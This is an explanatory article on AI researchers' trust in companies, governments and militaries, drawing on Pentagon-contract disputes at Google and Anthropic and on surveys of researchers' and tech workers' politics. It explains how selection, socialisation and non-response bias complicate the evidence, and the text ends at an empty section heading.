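# AI researchers' trust in companies and governments, and whether technical expertise brings ethical or political judgement

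## What the question is and who counts as an AI researcher

In April 2026, about 600 Google employees, most of whom worked with the company's AI systems, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep those systems out of the Pentagon's classified work, but Google agreed to the work within days.

AI researchers are people who publish on artificial intelligence or build AI systems. In 2018, a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. Google held firm in a later dispute over military work (Fortune, 2026). Such disputes raise three questions. How far do AI researchers trust the companies and governments that direct their work? How does their professional culture, meaning the habits, rewards and assumptions their field passes on about what counts as good work and as a real problem, shape which risks they take seriously? Does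 technical skill make anyone a better judge of ethical or political questions?

The third question is whether technical expertise brings ethical or political judgement. The Google signatories wrote that "as people working on AI" they knew the systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Engineers measure mistakes, but centralised power is a matter of governments, firms and laws, and it is less obvious why building models would qualify anyone to speak about it. The signatories added that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026). Perhaps it does, but people can have a duty to report a problem without being good at finding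 its cause.

### Trust in competence and trust in motives

Trust here means expecting an institution to act competently and in the public interest without anyone watching it at every step. The lack of oversight matters especially in classified work. The Pentagon's secret networks have no outside connection, and the letter's signatories argued that Google could not see how the military used its models there. That would leave "trust us" as the only guardrail, in the phrase reported by The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

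A person can trust a company's motives without trusting its ability to control how its AI is used, or the reverse. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that DeepMind had been "a dream company" with a reputation for serious research. Liguori came to distrust Google's motives, having lost confidence that it was loyal to the values it professed, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of BBC interviews. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind the same month, objected that Google's oversight was too weak to deploy AI safely in military settings, and that the company seemed to have no veto over what the Pentagon did and little knowledge of it. Even a company with good motives could have these problems. Google's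 spokesperson replied that the company reviews all such contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe channels for raising concerns.

Some cases fall between the two. Alex Turner, who also left DeepMind, wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) that powerful people and institutions "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure", and he gives a long account there of trying to stop the deal from inside. An institution may make promises sincerely and still break them when keeping them means giving something up. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the institution, that probably belongs with motives, because they need to know what it will do in that situation.

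The distinction between trusting a company's competence and trusting its motives matters because the remedies differ. Someone who doubts its competence will ask for more testing and better monitoring, while someone who doubts its motives will want an outsider to hold a veto and may think extra competence makes things worse. If a survey asks only "how much do you trust this company?", the answers can't separate the two doubts. It also matters which institution the question names, because a researcher who accepts the Google contract has to trust both Google and the Pentagon, possibly for different reasons.

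### Three things people call judgement

When people credit a researcher with good judgement about AI, they may mean skill at forecasting what a system will do, such as whether it will fail in bad weather. They may mean ethical judgement, which is skill in deciding what people ought to do and whose interests count. Or they may mean political judgement, which is skill in foreseeing how institutions and people will act and in weighing who should decide. Technical expertise, that is, tested skill in building or analysing AI systems, bears most directly on the forecasts, because an engineer who misjudges a system tends to find out when it breaks. (Forecasts about the next decade get no such quick correction, so the case for expertise is weaker there.)

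A single military contract can call for a technical forecast, an ethical judgement and a position on who should decide. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused a Pentagon demand to permit "any lawful use" of them. Its chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that today's best systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which is a forecast about the technology, and called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is an ethical claim. Amodei also took a position on who should decide, accepting that the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) makes military decisions and private companies do not, but insisting on keeping two exceptions in the contract.

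Suppose an engineer has tested a targeting model and found that it mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a military one, and one in 40 in heavy rain. Nobody is better placed to produce those figures, or to say whether another year's work would improve them. But the test data can't show whether one in 200 is acceptable if the alternative is a tired soldier who errs more often but whom a court can hold responsible. They also can't show whether the engineer, the company, a general or a legislature should set the limit. The engineer may have thought hard about both questions and may be wise about them, but that judgement hasn't been tested by their training or work.

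The dispute was largely about the political part. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said, according to Common Dreams, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Taken at face value, this means the two sides wanted similar conduct and disagreed about whether a supplier could insist on it. They also disagreed about the law. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so some mass surveillance may be legal. 王 reports that Google's contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human supervision and control". According to Kirsch, Google will not decide what is appropriate.

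Still, technical expertise can supply premises for ethical and political judgement. Amodei's argument about surveillance, for example, depends on the technical premise that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at huge scale. A philosopher who did not know this could reason well and still reach the wrong answer. It is an open question whether technical expertise contributes anything more than such premises.

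### Where AI researchers work

For much of the field's history, people could do leading AI research at a university, but that changed quickly. In a 2023 article in *Science*, summarised in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies had come to dominate the computing power, large datasets and skilled people that modern AI needs. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and industry's share of the very largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Differences in funding explain a good deal of this. In 2021 the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about what Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

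The newest figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They differ depending on what one counts.

| Measure | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 91.6% | 1.1% | no separate count |
| AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% | 12.4% |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% | 2.0% |

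The models in the top row come from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, not a full census, but the gap of 87 to one is large. The bottom row has recently shifted slightly toward academia. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs entering industry rose only from 278 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 103 to 145, according to figures charted by Stanford HAI.

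AI researchers are mostly academics if the term means people who publish papers, but mostly company staff if it means people who build the leading systems. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted anyone who had recently posted a paper in one of four AI categories of a large online repository. This included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Their answers are good evidence about the field as a whole, but much weaker evidence about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Petitions and resignations are slanted the other way, because they come mainly from people inside those companies.

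The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also underrepresents researchers in China. It was available only in English, and of the respondents who said where they worked, 8% named China and 25% named the United States. China produced 30 of the notable models of 2025, against 50 for the United States, and it publishes more AI papers than any other country. The respondents were 81% male, which is roughly in line with the field. Stanford HAI found that men outnumber women among AI authors and inventors in every country it tracked.

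A few employers matter a great deal. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code, so a researcher who leaves a frontier lab can no longer see much of what the lab is doing. Objecting to a particular kind of work is hard when most rivals do it too. According to Fortune (2026), by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all made Pentagon agreements similar to Google's, and only Anthropic had refused. Anthropic also supplied the military, but on its own terms.

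Competition for the most sought-after AI researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how scarcity gives these few people leverage over executives. Their pay also gives them more to lose. Most AI researchers have neither the money nor the leverage, so it would be a mistake to treat the opinions of the most sought-after few as those of the whole field.

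### Selection and socialisation

If company and university researchers differ in how much they trust AI companies, the gap could come from selection, meaning that different kinds of people joined the two groups, or from socialisation, meaning that belonging to a group changed the people in it.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 new PhDs trust AI companies and 500 do not. 400 of the trusting ones and 200 of the distrustful ones take company jobs, and the rest go to universities. Then 67% of the 600 company researchers trust AI companies, compared with 25% of the 400 university researchers. This 42-point gap comes entirely from which jobs people took, since nobody changed their mind.

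Suppose instead that trust plays no part in the choice of job. Companies again get 600 people and universities 400, and half of each group is trusting. Over the next five years, 100 of the doubters in companies become trusting, perhaps because they like their colleagues, and 100 of the trusting academics lose their trust. A survey in year five would show that 67% of company researchers and 25% of academics are trusting, the same as in the first case.

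To tell them apart, a researcher has to survey the same people before they take the job and again some years later. Comparing new recruits with veterans is easier but less reliable, because people leave. If 50 of the 200 doubters in the companies resign, trust among staff rises from 67% to 73%, and it looks as though working there longer increases trust. Liguori's and Kirsch's resignations each raised DeepMind's average trust very slightly.

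The claim that the professional culture of AI teaches people to worry about some risks and overlook others is a claim about socialisation. Differences between AI researchers and the public, or between AI researchers and philosophers, do not establish it, because the people who go into AI may have been different before they entered the field.

### Response rates and self-selection

The response rate of a survey is the share of people invited who answered, so it depends on what counts as answering. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Counting only those who finished gives 5.3%, and the analysed answers come from 4.3% of the people invited. Such low rates are not unusual, and the team cites a similar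 survey of AI scientists that got 8%.

A low response rate does no harm by itself, but self-selection does, because the opinions a survey is meant to measure also affect who answers. If a survey invites 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom distrust AI companies, and 7% of both groups reply, then 1,400 of the 7,000 answers are distrustful and the survey correctly reports 20%. But if the distrustful care more about the subject, so that 15% of them reply and only 5% of the rest do, then 3,000 of the 7,000 answers are distrustful and the survey reports 43%.

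A large sample does not prevent bias from non-response. With 7,000 answers the usual margin of error is about one percentage point, but that covers only chance variation in sampling people who are equally likely to reply. If nothing is known about the 93,000 who didn't reply, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% (if all of them trust the companies) to 96% (if none of them do). With an 80% response rate, the same 43% result would mean a true figure between 34% and 54%. The extremes are unlikely in practice, and researchers can narrow the range by checking whether respondents resemble the invited population in country, seniority or employer, though they can seldom check whether the two groups have similar levels of trust.

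People choose whether to sign an open letter, so the 600 Google signatures show that at least that many employees objected and were willing to have their employer know it, but not what share of the staff agreed. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared reprisals and damage to their careers if they spoke up, so it is also hard to treat silence as consent.

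## Surveys of trust in companies, governments and militaries

Surveys can reach researchers who would never sign an open letter. In autumn 2019, social scientists conducted the most detailed survey of AI researchers' trust in institutions. They contacted people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 people, or 17%, responded. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

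### The 2019 ratings

International bodies got the highest trust ratings. Research organisations run jointly by several governments, such as the physics laboratory CERN, averaged 2.08, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Most Western technology companies got middling ratings, above Facebook and the Chinese technology companies. National militaries also got low ratings, and the US military averaged 0.73.

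An average score of 1.5 might mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the respondents trust an organisation completely and the other half not at all. The US military's average of 0.73 leaves much less room for such a split. At most 37% of respondents can have given it a 2 or higher, even if everyone else gave it a 0.

The American public thinks better of its military, giving it an average score of 1.56. This figure comes from a June 2018 poll of 2,000 adults by Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In that poll, 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI, and about as many had that confidence in university researchers.

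The comparison is rough, because the two surveys were worded differently and the conferences draw authors from all over the world, and researchers outside the US have no particular reason to trust its military. But nationality can't fully explain the difference in trust. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI staff at American companies, most of them US citizens, and found that they also trusted the US military less than the public did.

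The 2019 respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They objected less to other military work, especially logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own employer began working on such weapons, and 25% said they would speak out. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and answering a questionnaire did not commit them to it.

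CERN and the UN are also fairly easy to trust with AI, since neither was competing to build it or had a product to protect. The EU has since passed a long and contested AI law, which gives researchers something to judge it by, so its score of 1.98 may have changed.

### What has changed at the companies

The company ratings have dated even more, above all for OpenAI. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's survey of the public gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit organisation. It later converted to a for-profit business, so anyone who trusted it in 2019 because it was a non-profit would now need a different reason. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued to undo the conversion, but the case ended in May 2026 on a procedural point that left the conversion legally intact, according to Echo Group (2026). By then OpenAI also had an agreement with the Pentagon.

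Google changed its position on military work in 2018, the year before the survey. After its staff revolted over Project Maven, it announced that it "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" (quoted in Aiken and colleagues). Respondents were therefore rating Google soon after it had given way to its staff, and before it overrode them in 2026.

Facebook's poor rating may be the most durable of these ratings. More than four in ten Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe had no confidence in the company. The poll came shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. But they had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017, so the scandal was not the original cause.

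Anthropic and xAI are missing from the 2019 ratings, because neither company existed yet.

### The gap between universities and companies

The best recent evidence on American experts is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,013 experts conducted between August and October 2024. Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and kept those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so not all of these experts build AI systems.

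Among respondents at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Overall, 55% of the experts lacked confidence in the companies, but this figure depends heavily on who was in the sample. A sample of only university and company staff would have needed about three academics for every company employee to reach 55%. With three company employees for every academic, the figure would have been 44%, no longer a majority. (Pew also included people in government, in non-profits and working for themselves, but too few to analyse separately.) Pew had no reliable count of American AI experts to weight its answers by, so the overall figure deserves less attention than the gap between academics and company employees.

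The public was at 59%, almost exactly level with the university experts. Since those experts generally understand the technology, this counts against the idea that people distrust AI companies because they don't understand it. The people who work for companies differed from both groups.

The survey of AI authors by O'Donovan and colleagues shows a milder version of the same pattern. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of industry respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public.

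Professors have also given harsher verdicts on the companies' leaders. In late October 2023, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for regulation, Axios, Syracuse University and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 professors of computer science and engineering, according to Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reported that 56% of the professors called these leaders somewhat or extremely disingenuous in doing so. This is one of the few survey questions about motives alone, since being disingenuous implies intent. Axios took the result as a sign of a deep divide between those who sell AI and those who study it. That may well be right, but the survey covered only professors, and some company staff might have said the same about their bosses.

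### Confidence in governments

University and company experts had similar confidence in the US government, so they disagree specifically about companies. Overall, 53% of the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew asked the public again in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the share of each group with little or no confidence. Each party's row includes people who lean towards it.

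| Group | Year | US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | US government to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2024 | 55% | 53% |
| US adults | 2024 | 59% | 62% |
| US adults | 2026 | 59% | 67% |
| Republicans | 2024 | 60% | 70% |
| Republicans | 2026 | 53% | 61% |
| Democrats | 2024 | 59% | 54% |
| Democrats | 2026 | 65% | 74% |

The two questions in the top row ask about different things, so similar answers don't show that experts distrust companies and the government equally. Regulating AI "effectively" depends mainly on competence, while developing it "responsibly" depends at least as much on motives. One university expert told Pew's interviewers that members of Congress, to judge by their hearings, "don't understand it at all". Better-informed legislators would resolve that complaint, but not a company expert's complaint that responsibility counted for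 too little when companies decided what to pursue and how fast to release it.

Pew finished its expert survey just before the 2024 presidential election, so the 53% should not be treated as current. Between 2024 and 2026, the public's overall lack of confidence in government regulation rose by only five points, but Democrats moved 20 points in one direction and Republicans nine points in the other. Much of the trust people report in the government is apparently trust in whoever is running it. Whether AI experts have shifted since the survey probably depends on their politics.

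Small changes in wording matter too. A CNN poll in June 2026 found that 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users, as Good Morning America reported. That is ten points higher than Pew's 59% for companies, but CNN asked about users' interests and offered different answers, so the gap doesn't show that trust fell in the spring.

Many experts who doubt the government still want it to do more. These views are compatible, because a person can think regulation is necessary and still have a low opinion of the government responsible for it. In 2024, 56% of the experts Pew surveyed worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, and about six in ten of the public agreed.

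In an earlier round of the professors' survey, in 2023, 37% favoured a new federal "Department of AI" to govern AI and 22% a global organisation or treaty, while only 16% chose Congress, according to Syracuse University Today's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023). The professors may have had good reasons for these preferences, but neither the department nor a global AI regulator existed at the time, so neither had made any decisions that could disappoint people.

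Recent evidence from outside the United States is mostly about the public. Stanford HAI drew on surveys from more than 30 countries between 2024 and 2026 and found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical. Researchers might differ by region in the same way, though the American figures show that experts at companies can differ widely from the people around them.

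In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts, who know governments better than they know AI. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI's development, Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Low expectations of government are therefore not limited to engineers.

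The largest gap in the evidence concerns researchers in China. In 2019, authors at two international conferences gave Chinese technology companies low ratings, and staff in American cities surveyed by Aiken and colleagues rated the Chinese government lowest of the institutions they were asked about. Neither result is a fair guide to how researchers in China regard their own companies and government. Anyone who surveyed them would also have to persuade them that it was safe to answer honestly about the government.

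### Trust in one's own employer and in the Pentagon

Aiken, Kagan and Page worked for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They wanted to know whether protests such as the one over Project Maven were typical of AI staff. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. Only 160 (4%) replied.

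According to CSET, 38% of those who answered the main question felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% were extremely negative. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a second survey and also finds that most technology professionals are willing to do such work.

Respondents' willingness to work on a Pentagon contract depended a good deal on its purpose. The team gave each respondent a randomly chosen description of an imaginary contract. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to work on it. When it was for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat, 42% (8 of 19) were. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference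 is unlikely to come from one group being more hawkish. The gap is probably real, but the groups were too small to show how large it is.

More than 75% of the survey's respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, and academia did equally well. Only a minority trusted "U.S. tech companies", and the same was true of the US government and the US military. Most respondents worked for US tech companies, so they generally trusted their own company but doubted the others.

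Zhang and Dafoe found nearly the opposite among the American public, who had more confidence in "tech companies" as a category than in any individual big company named in the survey. Companies seem to get this extra trust from belonging to the category, since being named didn't help.

Only 75 people answered the question about trust, so the 75% could be off by about ten points even if they were a random sample, which is a generous assumption with a 4% response rate. Aiken and colleagues did more checking than most survey researchers do. To test whether the subject had put people off, they removed references to national defence and security from some pilot invitations, and found no discernible difference in the response rate. Their respondents also resembled the people invited in both location and size of employer.

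### Why company researchers trust companies more

Selection, socialisation and better information could each produce the gap that Pew found, and each has something going for it.

Some selection certainly happens. Aiken's team asked 72 people whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions, and the decisions most often affected were where to work and which projects to take. People who avoid an employer because of its military contracts presumably also avoid employers they distrust for other reasons. But companies don't seem to simply attract people who are more trusting in general. Company staff in Pew's survey don't have more confidence in the government, so any selection would have to be based on attitudes to business in particular.

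Differences in field may also explain part of the gap. Pew's conferences included ethics and social science, and a scholar who studies the harms of AI is more likely to work at a university than at a chip company. Comparing all the academics with all the company staff therefore partly compares critics of AI with engineers. The balance of men and women could also matter, since 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, against 36% of the women. Comparing only machine-learning researchers, with men and women counted separately, would be more informative.

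In the CSET survey, people whose employers had done Pentagon-funded work were more positive about such work, and those who had worked on it directly were more positive still. Socialisation could explain this, if experience of the work changed people's minds, but so could self-selection. In the experiment, the most common reaction to a battlefield contract was to avoid working on it. If people do the same in real life, those with direct experience are the ones who didn't mind in the first place.

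The remaining possibility is that company staff may trust the companies because they know more about them, having seen the safety tests, internal arguments and abandoned launches. The high trust in employers fits this explanation, since people know their own employer best. But respondents did not place the same trust in other companies. If inside knowledge shows that most AI companies behave better than outsiders think, a thoughtful employee who has been pleasantly surprised by one company should raise their opinion of the others. If most companies instead deserve the low opinion that respondents had of them, many of these employees are wrong about their own. They might all work at the better companies, but this seems unlikely because the survey covered 62 employers.

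Insiders also often know little about who funds their work or about military AI projects. Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was funding the projects they worked on. Two-thirds were not at all familiar with the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted that February, and 59% knew nothing of specific Pentagon AI projects. An engineer can know the code and their close colleagues well but know almost nothing about the contracts. Insiders' knowledge may also be one-sided, because they see their colleagues every day but not the effects of their work on strangers.

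Technical knowledge therefore explains little of the gap, since university experts have it too. Knowledge of how companies behave may explain some of it, but loyalty or the wish to think well of one's own work would produce much the same survey answers. Toxicologists' opinions on chemical risks also vary with who employs them.

RAND, an American research organisation, designed a survey that could help to show whether technical knowledge explains differences in trust. It planned to put the same questions about military AI to software engineers at leading technology companies, graduates of leading computer science programmes and engineers in the defence industry. If people with similar training but different employers gave different answers, technical knowledge would be an unlikely cause. But because the survey would question people after they had chosen their jobs, it could not show whether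 their views had influenced that choice or their workplaces had shaped their views. The effect of inside information could be tested separately, by showing outside researchers what staff see and then asking them again.

### How little is known about frontier labs

The surveys don't establish a trend, because they sampled different groups. The 2019 survey asked conference authors around the world about trust, CSET asked American company staff in 2020, Axios asked professors in 2023, and Pew asked a mixed group about confidence in 2024. Even a large change in researchers' trust in AI companies over those five years would be hard to detect from these numbers.

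The surveys also provide very little evidence about the staff of frontier labs. Pew's company group includes anyone who works at a private business, which could be OpenAI or an insurance company with a data science team. In the CSET survey, 62% of respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and the 75 answers about trust would average only about one per employer across the 62 employers. The finding that people trust their own employer therefore can't show whether OpenAI's staff trust OpenAI.

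Outsiders would struggle to measure trust at a single lab. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 answers. At CSET's response rate of 4%, that means emailing about 2,400 of the lab's employees, and those who replied might still be the most contented or the angriest. A lab could get a far better response rate by surveying its own staff, but it would need to convince them that their answers were anonymous. The results would be useful to outsiders only if, before seeing them, the lab had promised to publish them.

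## Surveys of engineers' politics and of what they would do if pressed

The closest evidence on the politics of frontier lab staff comes from studies of the wider technology industry. These studies cover founders, software developers or everyone in a computing job, most of whom have never published on AI or built an AI system. The results for founders are some guide to the politics of the people who run AI companies, and those for Bay Area developers are some guide to the politics of the engineers who work beside AI researchers there. Neither is much use for guessing the politics of a machine-learning professor in Toronto or Beijing. Most of the data also predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

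### Founders want higher taxes and fewer rules

In February 2017, the Stanford academics Broockman and Malhotra and the journalist Ferenstein tried to survey 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018) reports that 691 (16%) replied. The team analysed the 603 who were US citizens or residents, most of them millionaires, and compared them with 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public who answered in the same week.

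Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Large majorities supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year (83%), universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82%), and same-sex marriage (96%). But most also thought it was too hard to fire workers (82%) and wanted trade unions to lose influence (74%). Only 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors wanted unions to lose influence.

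The team averaged each person's answers in each policy area into a score from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). On social issues the founders scored 0.19 higher than ordinary Democrats. On regulation they scored 0.15 lower than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors.

The team also asked people which of four statements about business and taxes came closest to their view. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each statement.

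| Group | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate lightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Regulate lightly, don't redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9 | 60.1 | 2.8 | 19.3 |
| Democratic donors | 62.6 | 34.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Republican donors | 2.8 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 74.7 |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8 | 34.5 | 9.3 | 27.4 |
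| Millionaires in the public | 31.8 | 30.3 | 9.1 | 28.8 |

About a third of both parties' supporters favor light regulation combined with redistribution, so the view is common, but the founders are unusual in that most of them hold it.

Broockman and colleagues tested whether self-interest explained the founders' dislike of regulation. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Of the founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was, although they had nothing to gain from higher flower prices. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' pricing was unfair. This is good evidence that the founders believe in markets generally. It can't show where the belief came from, and someone who made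 a fortune in a lightly regulated industry might well come to believe in light regulation for everyone.

Gregory Ferenstein, the journalist on the team, thinks that optimism links these views. He reports in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that 80% of the founders would choose economic growth over policies that secured equality but held growth back. If technology will make everyone better off, rules that slow it down do harm in a way that taxes sharing out the proceeds do not. People who reason this way about phones and taxis may do the same about AI.

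But there are reasons not to assume that they do. The survey's questions on regulation covered topics such as ride-hailing, gig work, drones and self-driving cars, which people did not expect to cause a catastrophe. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough, which is hard to reconcile with the founders' attitude. The founders may also have changed their minds. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023), Neil Malhotra, another of the survey's designers, suspected that technology elites had moved right on issues such as Covid restrictions and free speech, but he had no survey data to confirm it.

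### Staff in America and Europe

Employees' politics are different. In a 2023 article, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, of Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, compared American tech workers with employees in other sectors. Selling says in the institute's *Unique values among workers in tech* that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no sector was more anti-establishment. Anti-establishment views here include rejecting the mainstream media and criticising the two-party system and established politicians. The institute cites tech workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020 as an example of their left-wing sympathies.

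Tech workers ranked second furthest left of eighteen sectors, but the ranking doesn't show the distance between sectors. They could be far to the left of the sector in third place or almost level with it.

The anti-establishment finding matters most for the question of trust. If people who build technology tend to dislike authority of any kind, their low opinion of governments and big companies may reflect their temperament more than anything those institutions have done. The 2019 survey of conference authors gives some reason to doubt this, because its respondents rated the European Union and the United Nations, both firmly part of the establishment, near the top.

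In *Let this sink in*, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2025) analysed the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Tech workers in other countries mostly shared the cultural liberalism of American tech workers, but not their economic views or anti-establishment attitudes. Hostility to authority therefore seems less likely to come from technical work itself than from something about the United States or the Americans who choose the industry.

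The same research group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also studied the basic values that underlie tech workers' political opinions. *The high-tech elite?* (2026), by Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein, uses European Social Survey data from 2012 to 2020 and a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that places values on two scales, one between openness to change and conservation, the other between concern for others and concern for one's own success and status. Because the survey recruits representative samples of the population, it avoids a weakness of most research on the subject, which relies on tech workers who volunteer for a study of tech workers.

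European tech workers valued openness to change, individualism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and cared less than others about tradition and conformity. Developers, who design and build systems, differed from other occupations, while tech staff who did not develop software had much the same values as managers and professionals elsewhere. A study that groups a company's developers with its support staff will therefore understate how unusual the developers are, and AI researchers are presumably closer to the developers.

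An early version of the study, Be'ery and Epstein's *The High-Tech Elite?* (2023), found that computing specialists cared more than the general population about people in general but less about the people close to them. In other elite occupations, the two kinds of concern rose or fell together. Be'ery and Epstein interpret the computing specialists' pattern as a wish to improve the wider world rather than serve one's own community. People with this wish might find risks to humanity more pressing than harm to their neighbours, though the study included no questions about either.

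The differences shrank when the two researchers allowed for age, sex, education and income. Developers are mostly young, well-educated men, and part of what looks like software culture is what such men think in any job. *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2025) concludes that hiring a more diverse staff would change the values behind the technology, but that follows only if the new recruits keep their values after they arrive.

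### Whether the work forms the values

Whether they would keep them depends on how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from socialisation. To look for selection, Broockman and colleagues surveyed Stanford undergraduates in March 2018. Of the computer science students, 57% chose the founders' favourite combination of light regulation and redistribution, compared with 39% of the biology students. Neither group had yet made a career in industry, which suggests that founders hold some of these views before they start companies.

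The survey is not conclusive, because the students had already taken computer science courses and knew what kind of job was likely to follow. It also gives some evidence of socialisation, since the computer science students agreed with other Democrats on trade unions and not with the founders. People may come to dislike unions when they start to employ others.

Older data are another reason to doubt that engineering itself makes people liberal. *Political Ideologies and Moral Foundations of Engineering Professionals in the United States* (Kim and Jesiek, 2023) cites research in which 53% of engineers at two Massachusetts companies in 1972 called themselves Republicans, compared with 30% of people in a national survey. Two companies may not represent the whole profession, but the contrast with today's tech workers is large. Developers are probably liberal now because of who enters the field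 and the environment they work in, rather than the technical work itself.

A study that follows the same people over time could improve on any of the evidence above. Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan plan one in *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. They will look at people before university, after they start it, and as they enter and continue in work, and will separate developers from other computing specialists. They will compare each person with themselves at other times, so that lasting differences between people aren't mistaken for the effects of a job.

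The team registered its plan in February 2026 and has so far published only the design. Even a clear result would be about German developers in general, and a lab with an unusually strong sense of mission could influence its staff more than an ordinary software firm does.

### The gap between staff and executives

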